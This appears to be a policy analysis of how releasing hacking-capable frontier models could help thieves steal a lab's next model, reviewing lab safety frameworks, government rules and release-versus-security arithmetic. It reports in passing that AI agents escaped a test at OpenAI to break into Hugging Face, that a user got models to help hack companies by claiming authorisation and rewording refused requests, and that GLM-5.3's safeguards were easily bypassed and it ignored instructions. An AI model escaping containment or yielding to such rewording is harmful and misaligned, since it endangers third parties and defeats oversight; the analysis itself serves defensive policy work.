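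Most organisations will also have to rely on tools made by the frontier labs, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British think tank. Anthropic now lets customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them direct access to the model, and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Those customers depend on continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's two best models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

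AI could therefore make the internet as a whole less safe while making a leading lab safer. The lab would still be exposed, though, because attackers can reach it through its less secure suppliers.

The lab's advantage is smaller in other ways too. It gets early access only to its own models. The three researchers who broke into OpenAI in September used an Anthropic model, and the route they took was still open despite anything OpenAI had found with its own models. Smaller labs may never have the best model. A leading lab also attracts attackers who would not target a hospital, so it needs much better defenses than the average organization to be equally safe.

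Labs also change their systems constantly, and AI helps them write new code faster. Suppose a lab starts with 100 flaws, removes 80% of its flaws before each release, and then adds 50 more with new code. It would have 70 flaws after the first round, 64 after the second and about 62 in the long run. If the lab also searched new code before using it, and this halved the new flaws to 25 a round, the total would settle at about 31.

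### How to tell which side is ahead

Counting the flaws that AI finds doesn't answer the question. A higher count may mean that defenders are searching better, or that the software was worse than anyone thought. The open letter proposes more useful measures, such as how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether their fixes work. For a lab worried about its weights, these would be the most informative:

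| Measurement | Good sign for defenders | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that a new model finds in code the last one searched | fewer with each model | many more in Firefox after the switch to Mythos Preview |
| Share of reported open-source flaws with a patch | rising | about 12% of those Anthropic reported |
| Time to install a fix, compared with time to build an attack from it | installing is faster | no regular figures from any lab |
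| Time before a lab notices an intruder | shorter after each release | about two weeks in Anthropic's April break-in |

The first measurement needs repeating on the same code with about the same computing budget, because a longer search finds more flaws even with the same model.

A lab could also directly test whether a new model helps it more than it helps attackers. It would first hire a red team to attack its systems with the best model already on the market. The lab would then use the new model to find and repair weaknesses, and an equally skilled team would attack with the new model. If the first team succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the second in 12%, the lab has gained more from the new model than its attackers have. If the second succeeds in 38%, the lab needs to make more repairs before it releases the model.

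## How do labs and governments decide on release now?

Before releasing a model, the leading labs mainly consider what customers could do with it and what it might do on its own. They also consider theft, but mostly theft of that same model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company handles dangerous abilities in its models. None of these frameworks requires the company to check whether a release would make its next model easier to steal. Governments have concentrated on who may use a model and have set few firm rules on how well a lab must guard it.

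### What triggers extra protection

| Framework | Hacking ability that triggers protection | Security for the weights | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | nothing tied to hacking | does not apply |
| OpenAI, "High" | automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws | OpenAI's own standard | before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | working zero-day attacks on many hardened systems without human help, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets from one high-level instruction | stricter controls | during development too |
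| Google DeepMind | enough help with major attacks to cause severe extra harm | about RAND's level 2 | mainly before general release |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth concerns AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. A model could therefore become far better at hacking without crossing any of them.

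Yet hacking drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than any other subject, according to security blogger Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Zvi finds it odd to leave hacking out, though he accepts the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to count. The theft loop weakens that argument, because a break-in that harms nobody directly could still give a thief a model that helps with something much worse.

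### How Anthropic's policy treats theft

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for any model that could replace scarce weapons experts or a lab's whole research staff, but it won't commit to following this recommendation alone. Its own plans are looser. It will keep at least its current ASL-3 protections and fund ambitious security research. It also plans to log all critical AI development so that models can search the records for threats, including from insiders.

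Under these recommendations, a developer would have to argue that neither customers nor thieves could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The policy treats use and theft as separate ways to get access to the same model, but in the theft loop an attacker pays for access to one model and uses it to steal the next. Anthropic does plan for a similar danger from inside the company, that an AI with goals its makers didn't intend could tamper with the training of its successor.

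Security can fall when a lab doesn't account for models helping attackers steal later ones. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic exempted all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Previously, the only insiders exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards) than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. This may be right for amateur weapon makers, but someone who wants a model to help with the next theft needs only one copy, and one insider could supply it.

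The timing of risk reports leaves another gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it promises an extra analysis, but only of weapons, misbehaving AI and automated research. It can therefore release a model that is much better at hacking without publishing a new assessment of whether its own defences still hold.

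### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

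Version 3.0 ended that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Some AI safety researchers replied that the change made voluntary commitments less credible.

Anthropic's argument is weaker for theft than for some other risks. A lab that guards its weights well protects its own model, whatever other labs do, and stops competitors from catching up by stealing it. But thieves who fail at one lab can try another with a similar model, so the lab benefits more from its security than the rest of the world does.

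Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a model that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until the lead disappears. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic (2026) added in its log of policy changes in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. A pause would therefore be optional for a model that was excellent at hacking but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers.

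The written rules are an imperfect guide to what labs will do. Zvi expects labs to act on an obvious danger even when a model is technically below a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, described below, fits the first prediction.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for any model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, when it would be most valuable to steal, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

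OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, includes risk tiers for hacking and a section on security. OpenAI (2026) says that it wrote this document to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis for managing the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

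In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends only about RAND's security level 2 for a model that crosses its hacking threshold. Level 2 should stop most lone professionals, but a crime syndicate could probably get past it and steal a model that would help it attack its next target. Google DeepMind recommends levels 3 and 4 only for models that speed up or automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it addresses its recommendations to the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what other labs do.

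### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it wouldn't offer the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links the decision mainly to the model's hacking ability. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and have a working attack the next morning. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so a general release would have let attackers search for the same flaws before anyone could fix them.

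Digital Watch places the model at or near an ASL-3 threshold for hacking, but Anthropic's policy has no such threshold. The company held the model back even though no rule required it to.

Theft wasn't among the stated reasons for restricting the model. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. It offered the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so copies of the weights probably sat on other companies' machines. With so few users, though, the restriction probably kept the weights on fewer machines than a wider release would have.

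In late March, security researchers found that nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files, including a draft post about the model, were open to anyone because the company's publishing system made files public by default. Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed and announce it earlier than planned. Finding the files didn't require a hacking model, and any thief who read them would have learned that Anthropic had something new worth stealing.

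According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic kept its next model, Mythos 5, from general release until it had built stronger filters, then sold the same weights with those filters under the name Fable 5. The release therefore depended on what customers could get the model to do, not on how easily a thief could copy the weights.

### Model 2

Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Its official reason for not releasing Model 2 was unrelated to danger.

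Zvi suggests other possible reasons. Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic may think that releasing it would be dangerous or would speed up other labs. On one general index of ability, Model 2 is only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5, but its lead is much larger at the work Anthropic's researchers do. This fits the idea that Model 2 is specialised, though it would also make the model attractive to a rival lab.

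Keeping Model 2 internal prevents attackers from renting it and lets its weights stay on fewer machines. But Anthropic's staff and agents use it heavily, so many people and programs still have some access. Under its policy, Anthropic must report on an internal model that poses much greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than earlier models did, but not on one just because it would be valuable to a thief.

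### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
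| 28 August | restarted a large training run under new security rules |
| 1 September | rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating |
| 3 September | released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to Astra's abilities and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. OpenAI moved risky work into stronger isolation, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work it checks.

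OpenAI's own experts then ran tests that confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

As part of the response, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra's weights and tightened access to them. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also applies these steps to similar models. Many of the measures meant to contain Astra would also help to stop thieves, since an intruder who takes over one program should no longer be able to reach the rest of the network.

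OpenAI named two dangers that it had to prevent before releasing GPT-6 Astra: malicious users, and the model taking harmful actions without permission. It didn't name theft of its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three kinds of disaster that the company planned for: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of essential infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A customer who used Astra to steal OpenAI's next model could do great damage without directly causing any of these.

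One of OpenAI's tests, Sandbox Bench, comes close to the missing check. Its 22 challenges are built around software like that in OpenAI's own internal systems, including programs that control outgoing internet traffic. Astra broke through 10 of them, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

| Type of software | Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Astra solved |
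|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that run other code | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Programs that read files | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Programs that control outgoing traffic | 3 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI points out that its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because further barriers surround them. It uses the results to decide where to strengthen this first layer of defence. But a tenfold improvement against software like a lab's own should matter to a release decision. OpenAI could extend the test to the remaining barriers to see how far an outsider with the released version would get.

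### What OpenAI released

Most customers got Astra with strict filters. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On one set of tasks that required building an attack to prove a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with the normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

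Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tried ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. They would then face separate filters and might lose their account. Together, the refusals, filters and account bans make a rented model much less useful for breaking into a lab.

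Access programmes for trusted users also create accounts worth stealing. OpenAI treats this as a risk and requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security. Here the company considers that an attacker might steal access to a better model, but only through a customer's account.

### Government limits on who may use a model

Security requirements and limits on who can use a model can each interrupt the theft loop. If user limits keep hackers from renting the first model, they have less help breaking into the lab. Even with that help, they may fail to steal the next model if the lab guards it well enough.

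In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the government's other actions amounted to a licensing system.

Early access could give officials time to test whether a new model would help someone break into the lab that made it. Outsiders can't tell whether officials run such tests, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the framework, according to The Information. Early access also adds risk, because thieves could target anyone who can use the unreleased model.

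The government used much stronger powers on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, including Fable, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Customers got them back on 1 July.

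The order was apparently a response to the models' hacking ability. It stopped foreign hackers from openly renting the models, but it also stopped foreign companies from using them for defence. The licence requirement didn't make the weights harder to copy. Stealing them was already illegal, and a spy agency willing to do that would ignore the licence requirement too. If the order had lasted, it might have given foreign states more reason to steal the weights, because they could no longer buy access to the models.

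OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so under its own framework it could have offered the model more widely once the safeguards were ready. Limiting the first release made most attackers wait longer to rent the model, but didn't in itself protect the weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how companies run and contain the model. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, because the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI, and a rule that covered only public release would not have prevented that.

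### Government rules on guarding the weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from people inside or outside the company who might alter or transfer them. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a lab can comply by accurately describing modest protections and keeping to them.

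The law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency stole a frontier model and used it quietly to hack other companies, the lab might not have to report the theft under that rule.

The European Union's AI Act is firmer and requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. According to Digital Watch, the maximum penalty under the Act's August 2026 phase is 3% of a company's global revenue.

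Under the code, a company must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Anthropic's protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, so they may not be enough. A company must also report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The code exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from them.

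Companies must consider the present and expected abilities of their models when choosing which attackers to stop. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing the theft loop. The more natural reading is that a more capable model needs better protection because stealing it would do more harm. But regulators could also read it to mean that a lab must strengthen its defences before releasing a model that will make criminals better at hacking.

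In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter rules for the United States. Developers would have to assess four risks, including hacking, although Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for hacking. They would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, regularly attack their own defences, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if it caused no harm. Outside testers with early access to a model would need strong security too.

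Anthropic also proposes several ways for a government agency to block or restrict dangerous models, though some of these options would require a court's approval. If the agency also had the results of a lab's security tests, it could delay a release until the lab had repaired its defences. But the proposal would require a lab's security to match only the damage a theft could do, even though the security it needs also depends on how much its latest release has helped attackers.

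## How should a release decision count the risk to the lab's own models?

A lab should count only the risk of theft that a release adds, and weigh it against what the release is worth:

expected cost of release = added chance of theft × loss if a theft happens

Releasing a model often adds less than it seems to the chance that attackers steal the lab's next one, because they will soon get an equally good model from someone else. When that is true, holding a model back protects the lab much less than better security does.

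### A worked example

Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a lab's next model within a year if they have no access to a model as capable as its current one, and a 16% chance if they have access all year. If the lab keeps its current model private but another developer offers an equally capable one in four months, attackers will have the same help for the other eight months. If the risk is steady, the chance of theft without a release is then about 14%. Releasing the model now would therefore add 2 percentage points to the risk, compared with 6 if no other developer offered an equally capable model that year.

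More generally, let a be the yearly chance of theft when attackers lack such a model, b the chance when they have one, and t the number of months until a substitute arrives (up to 12). Over the year, the release adds:

(1 − a)^(t/12) × (1 − b)^(1 − t/12) − (1 − b)

| Months until attackers have a substitute | Points the release adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 3.4 |
| 12 or more | 6.0 |

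Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how much a theft would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the lab $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion, mostly through hacking with the stolen model. Suppose also that waiting four months would cost the lab $1 billion in sales and its customers $0.5 billion in missed benefits.

| What the lab counts | Expected loss from theft | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
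|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, its own losses | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | wait |
| 2 points, its own losses | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | release |
| 2 points, everyone's losses | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | wait |

The expected loss from a theft should include the later thefts it makes more likely. In the earlier arithmetic, a stolen model raised the chance of a second theft by 23 percentage points. If every theft did that, later thefts would add about 30% to the expected loss, which is significant but wouldn't change most decisions. Attackers can also use the released model against other labs, and the lab that releases it has little financial reason to count those thefts. A lab that considers only its own losses would therefore release too early, even if it counts them correctly.

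The estimate of 2 points assumes steady risk, so it can be too low. Intruders who get in during the first four months may still be there after a substitute arrives, as the hackers at NXP stayed for more than two years. A theft during those months would also do unusual damage if the lab were about to finish training its best model.

Releasing a model may make a substitute arrive sooner. Zhipu used American models to help train GLM-5.3 in hacking. If keeping a model private would delay the substitute from four months to eight, the release adds about 4 points instead of 2.

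Safeguards reduce the 16% figure, which should describe the model customers can use, with its filters on. If the filters withhold 80% of the help with hacking, the yearly chance of theft while that model is on sale is about 11%, and selling it for four months adds only 0.4 percentage points.

### How soon will attackers have a substitute?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones less than four months after Mythos Preview. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it "significantly below" the best models in their July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

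Whether Kimi K3 counts as a substitute for a leading model depends on whether a thief can make repeated attempts. At its success rate of one in ten, ten runs would give a thief about a 65% chance of at least one success if the runs were independent, about the same as one run with a leading model. But the simulation had no security team, and against a lab with one, ten noisy attempts would be much worse for the thief than a single attempt.

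More attempts would have helped less with breaking into well-made software. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the Chrome browser test, and never ran code of its own choosing there. A thief who needed a new way into a lab's hardened systems would still have wanted a closed model.

The next open model narrowed the gap within weeks. On 14 August, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to the company's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.3 was also slower at developing attacks. It completed 130 tasks in six hours in a timed test, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in the first two hours.

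Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They also got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Irregular's tests also showed a large advance. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it a risky tool for a thief trying to stay hidden.

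Four months is at the short end of the range. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, however, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. With a gap that long, the release in the example adds about 3 points.

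A lab should estimate how soon attackers will have another model as good as the one it is about to release, even if that model is well short of the best in existence. The wait could be a few weeks if the release is a modest improvement and much longer if it is a large one. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on AISI's hardest range suggests that the usual lag between closed and open models may be a poor guide to how soon open models will match Astra. Attackers don't need to wait for an open model if another lab already sells an equally good one with weak filters.

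### What each policy would change

| Policy | What it buys | What it costs | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the lab's own defences with the new model | an estimate of the added risk and a list of repairs | skilled staff, and the danger that a test escapes | OpenAI is automating such tests; Nevo wants government teams to run them |
| Reach a set security level first | less risk from every attacker, whichever model they use | months or years of work, slower research | Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend levels but don't bind themselves |
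| Give defenders access first | time to fix flaws | lost sales; other users wait | Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu |
| Vet users for hacking work | less help for most criminals | paperwork, blocked legitimate work | Anthropic, OpenAI; Zhipu for some functions |
| Watch accounts for interest in AI labs | early warning of an attack | false alarms, less privacy | labs watch for hacking in general |
| Secure a model before training it | protection while a theft would do most harm | delayed training | OpenAI for Astra; the SL5 Task Force |

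The worked example gives a rough idea of how much these policies can achieve. Suppose better security halves the chance of theft, with or without the new model. In the earlier arithmetic, a lab could do that by halving the attacker's chance of success at one stage of a break-in.

| What the lab does | Chance of theft within a year |
|---|---|
| Releases at once | 16.0% |
| Releases with vetting and filters that withhold 80% of the help | 14.4% |
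| Waits four months | 14.0% |
| Improves security, then releases | 8.0% |
| Improves security and waits four months | 7.0% |

Vetting and filters reduce the risk almost as much as waiting does, and customers get the model immediately. But neither approach reduces it nearly as much as better security, because attackers can soon get the same help from a substitute. Better security would lose this advantage only if the improvements were much weaker than the example assumes or took most of the year to build.

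### Testing the model on the lab's own defences

A lab could replace the invented 10% and 16% with its own figures by running the comparison described earlier, in which one red team uses the old model and another uses the new one. Of the six policies, only this one directly measures how much releasing a model would help attackers steal the next.

A few failed attacks prove very little. If a red team fails 20 times out of 20, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts in a year would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show at the same confidence that the chance is below 1% per attempt, the lab would need about 300 failures in a row.

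Human teams can't attack that often, but AI agents can. The quickest run on Zero Energy cost $50, and 300 attempts at that price would cost about $15,000. OpenAI said in August that it was investing in such tests, with its own models continuously simulating attacks on the boundaries of its research systems. However, repeated runs of one model tend to try similar things, so 300 of them are weaker evidence than 300 independent attackers would be. Agents also can't test whether an employee would take a bribe.

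The test needs to be contained, because a lab that tests a strong model's hacking on its real network might cause the break-in it hopes to prevent. OpenAI's July incident began as a hacking test. Testing on a copy of the network with fake weights would be safer, provided the copy has the same security flaws as the original.

### Security before release, or before training?

A rule that a lab must reach some security level before it releases a model still lets the lab train a much better model in the meantime and keep it on the same poorly guarded machines. The rule does give the lab a strong reason to finish the security work quickly, because it can't earn money from the model until then. OpenAI finished that work for Astra in less than four weeks.

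If the rule made a lab wait years to reach RAND's security level 4, open models would probably overtake the model it was holding back. The lab would lose sales, and the delay itself would add little protection, although the security work would add a lot.

Securing a model before training it protects the model from the moment it becomes worth stealing. It also protects models that a lab never means to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before restarting it. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

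OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Labs have reason to hesitate, since a competitor that skips such precautions gets ahead.

A lab also has to predict how capable a model will be before the model exists. OpenAI's suspicions about Astra came too late to protect the earlier work. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a model that finishes training in six months will manage hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as today's best model can. A lab could plan its security for that future model instead of the one it has, and add a margin because recent models have exceeded the trend.

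### Who gets the model, and who is watching

Fasano and colleagues defend Anthropic's choice to give Mythos Preview to defenders first, which gave them nearly five months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu gave selected security partners access and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Two weeks is enough to find flaws but rarely enough to fix them and install the fixes. A lab best protects its next model from theft if its own suppliers are among the first to get access, and they may not be the most important companies for the internet as a whole.

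*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Zhipu's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models. A case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) shows why checking users may work better than checking requests. A young man with little apparent skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests, and he got around each objection by rewording. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent. Labs that vet users try to learn this in advance by asking for an employer, a contract or proof that the user owns the systems they want to test.

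Vetting fails when someone steals a vetted user's account, as criminals did with the API key they used for three weeks. It also keeps out honest people who lack the right documents, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk and checks more of their activity for signs of hacking.

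A lab could also look for customers who study AI labs in particular. Warning signs might include questions about a lab's suppliers, the software it uses to run models, or the staff who manage its weights. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have publicly described monitoring of this kind, though a lab that does it would have good reason to keep the details secret.

False alarms would make it impractical to monitor all customers for signs that they plan to steal a model. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 10 million accounts belong to people planning such a theft, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. Investigators would have to find 18 would-be thieves among about 10,000 innocent people, including journalists, job applicants and security researchers. If the lab instead monitored only 50,000 accounts with advanced hacking access, and ten of the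 would-be thieves were among them, about one flag in seven would be correct. Monitoring therefore works best together with vetting who gets that access.

An attacker can avoid a lab's monitoring by using a different lab's model, as the three researchers did when they used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI. To catch this, labs would have to warn each other, which means sharing information about customers with direct competitors. A lab that searches its customers' conversations for interest in the lab itself could also misuse the results, for instance against a critic or a journalist, so somebody outside the company should check how it uses them.

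### Does training create the target, rather than release?

A model is worth stealing as soon as it exists, whether or not the lab releases it. In the example, this accounts for most of the risk, because the chance of theft is 10% even if attackers get no help from a new model. A lab that stopped releasing models but kept training them would still face that risk, and would have less income to spend on security.

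This is a good argument for securing models before training them, but it doesn't show that release is harmless. Release gives attackers a better tool and usually puts copies of the weights on more machines, and both can make the next theft easier.

### Don't states have their own models?

Attackers have other models they can use, and China's are good. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can turn to open models. An intelligence agency can also retrain an open model on its own collection of attacks, and it might have a private model better than any that labs sell.

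If so, a release adds little to the danger from the strongest states. But other attackers don't have these resources. Suppose that 5 of the 6 points in the example come from criminals and 1 from states. Vetting that stopped 80% of the help to criminals and none of the help to states would cut the 6 points to 2, even before counting the substitute. Against states, the lab has to rely on its defences, particularly those that work even against skilled attackers, such as hardware limits on outgoing data.

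### Can a lab learn more by letting attackers in?

When attackers rent a model, they leave records that can be valuable to the lab. Anthropic used such records to learn about the group it links to Russian espionage, including one operator's online alias, the names of the group's malware, and its targets. It shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic would not have had these records if the group had used a downloaded model.

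The benefit of monitoring could outweigh the risk. In the example, release raises the chance of theft from 14% to 16%. If monitoring exposed one in eight of the plots that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall back to 14%. That rate seems achievable against criminals, who are often careless. A state planning to steal from Anthropic is unlikely to do sensitive work on Anthropic's own servers, though it might use a rented model for routine tasks and reveal something about its plans.

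This objection justifies a monitored release but not publishing the weights, because the lab can't monitor how published weights are used. The objection also depends on the lab noticing the plot in time.

### What does delay cost everyone else?

Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't.

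Delay also lets a few companies and governments decide who gets protection. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. After the sudden loss of access in June, they recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access. A lab that keeps its best model to itself can also use it for its own research while competitors and critics can't examine it.

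The calculation suggests a limit on delay. In the example, each month of waiting avoids about half a point of risk until attackers have a substitute, and none after that, while the harm to customers and defenders keeps growing. A lab that holds a model back for fear of theft should therefore set an end date, no later than when it expects attackers to have something as good. It can postpone that date if the substitute is late, but it should have to give a reason.

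### Does one lab's restraint matter if others release?

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security everywhere. This view is mostly right for a lab whose models are no better than its competitors', because withholding a model achieves almost nothing when an equally good one is already on sale with the same safeguards.

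The argument is weaker for a lab that is well ahead, because its own release determines when attackers get the new ability. It can also lead several labs to make a mistake that none would make alone. Suppose two labs have equally good models and each expects the other to release within four months, so each counts only 2 points of added risk and releases its model. If both had waited a year, and nobody else had caught up, each would have avoided 6 points.

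An agreement between labs could prevent this, but it would have to include every developer near the frontier. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models apparently doesn't cover open ones so far. An agreement that also left out open models would last only until the next good one appeared.

### Which policies hold up?

Securing a model before training it is the most robust option, because it works whether or not the lab releases anything and whatever other labs do. This assumes that a lab's defences can keep improving as attackers get better models. If a determined state can break in anyway, the security work still helps against everyone else, and withholding releases wouldn't stop that state either.

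Testing the lab's own defences by attacking them before release is worth doing under almost any assumptions, because it costs little compared with training a model and could show that the invented figures here are far too high or too low. But it helps only if the lab is prepared to delay the release when the results are bad.

While the released model is clearly better than anything attackers can download, vetting and account monitoring are useful, mainly against criminals. After that, monitoring still reveals careless attackers, but strict vetting probably hurts defenders more than thieves. Giving defenders access first makes sense if they can install their fixes before attackers can download a comparable model. Two weeks is rarely long enough for that, but four months may be.

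A long delay is justified only for a lab with a large lead, weak defences and a model that greatly improves attackers' chances. Even then, the lab should use the time to improve its security. In the example, once the lab has halved the chance of theft, release adds 1 percentage point to it instead of 2. The expected loss to everyone falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, which is less than the $1.5 billion cost of waiting, so the lab can release the model.
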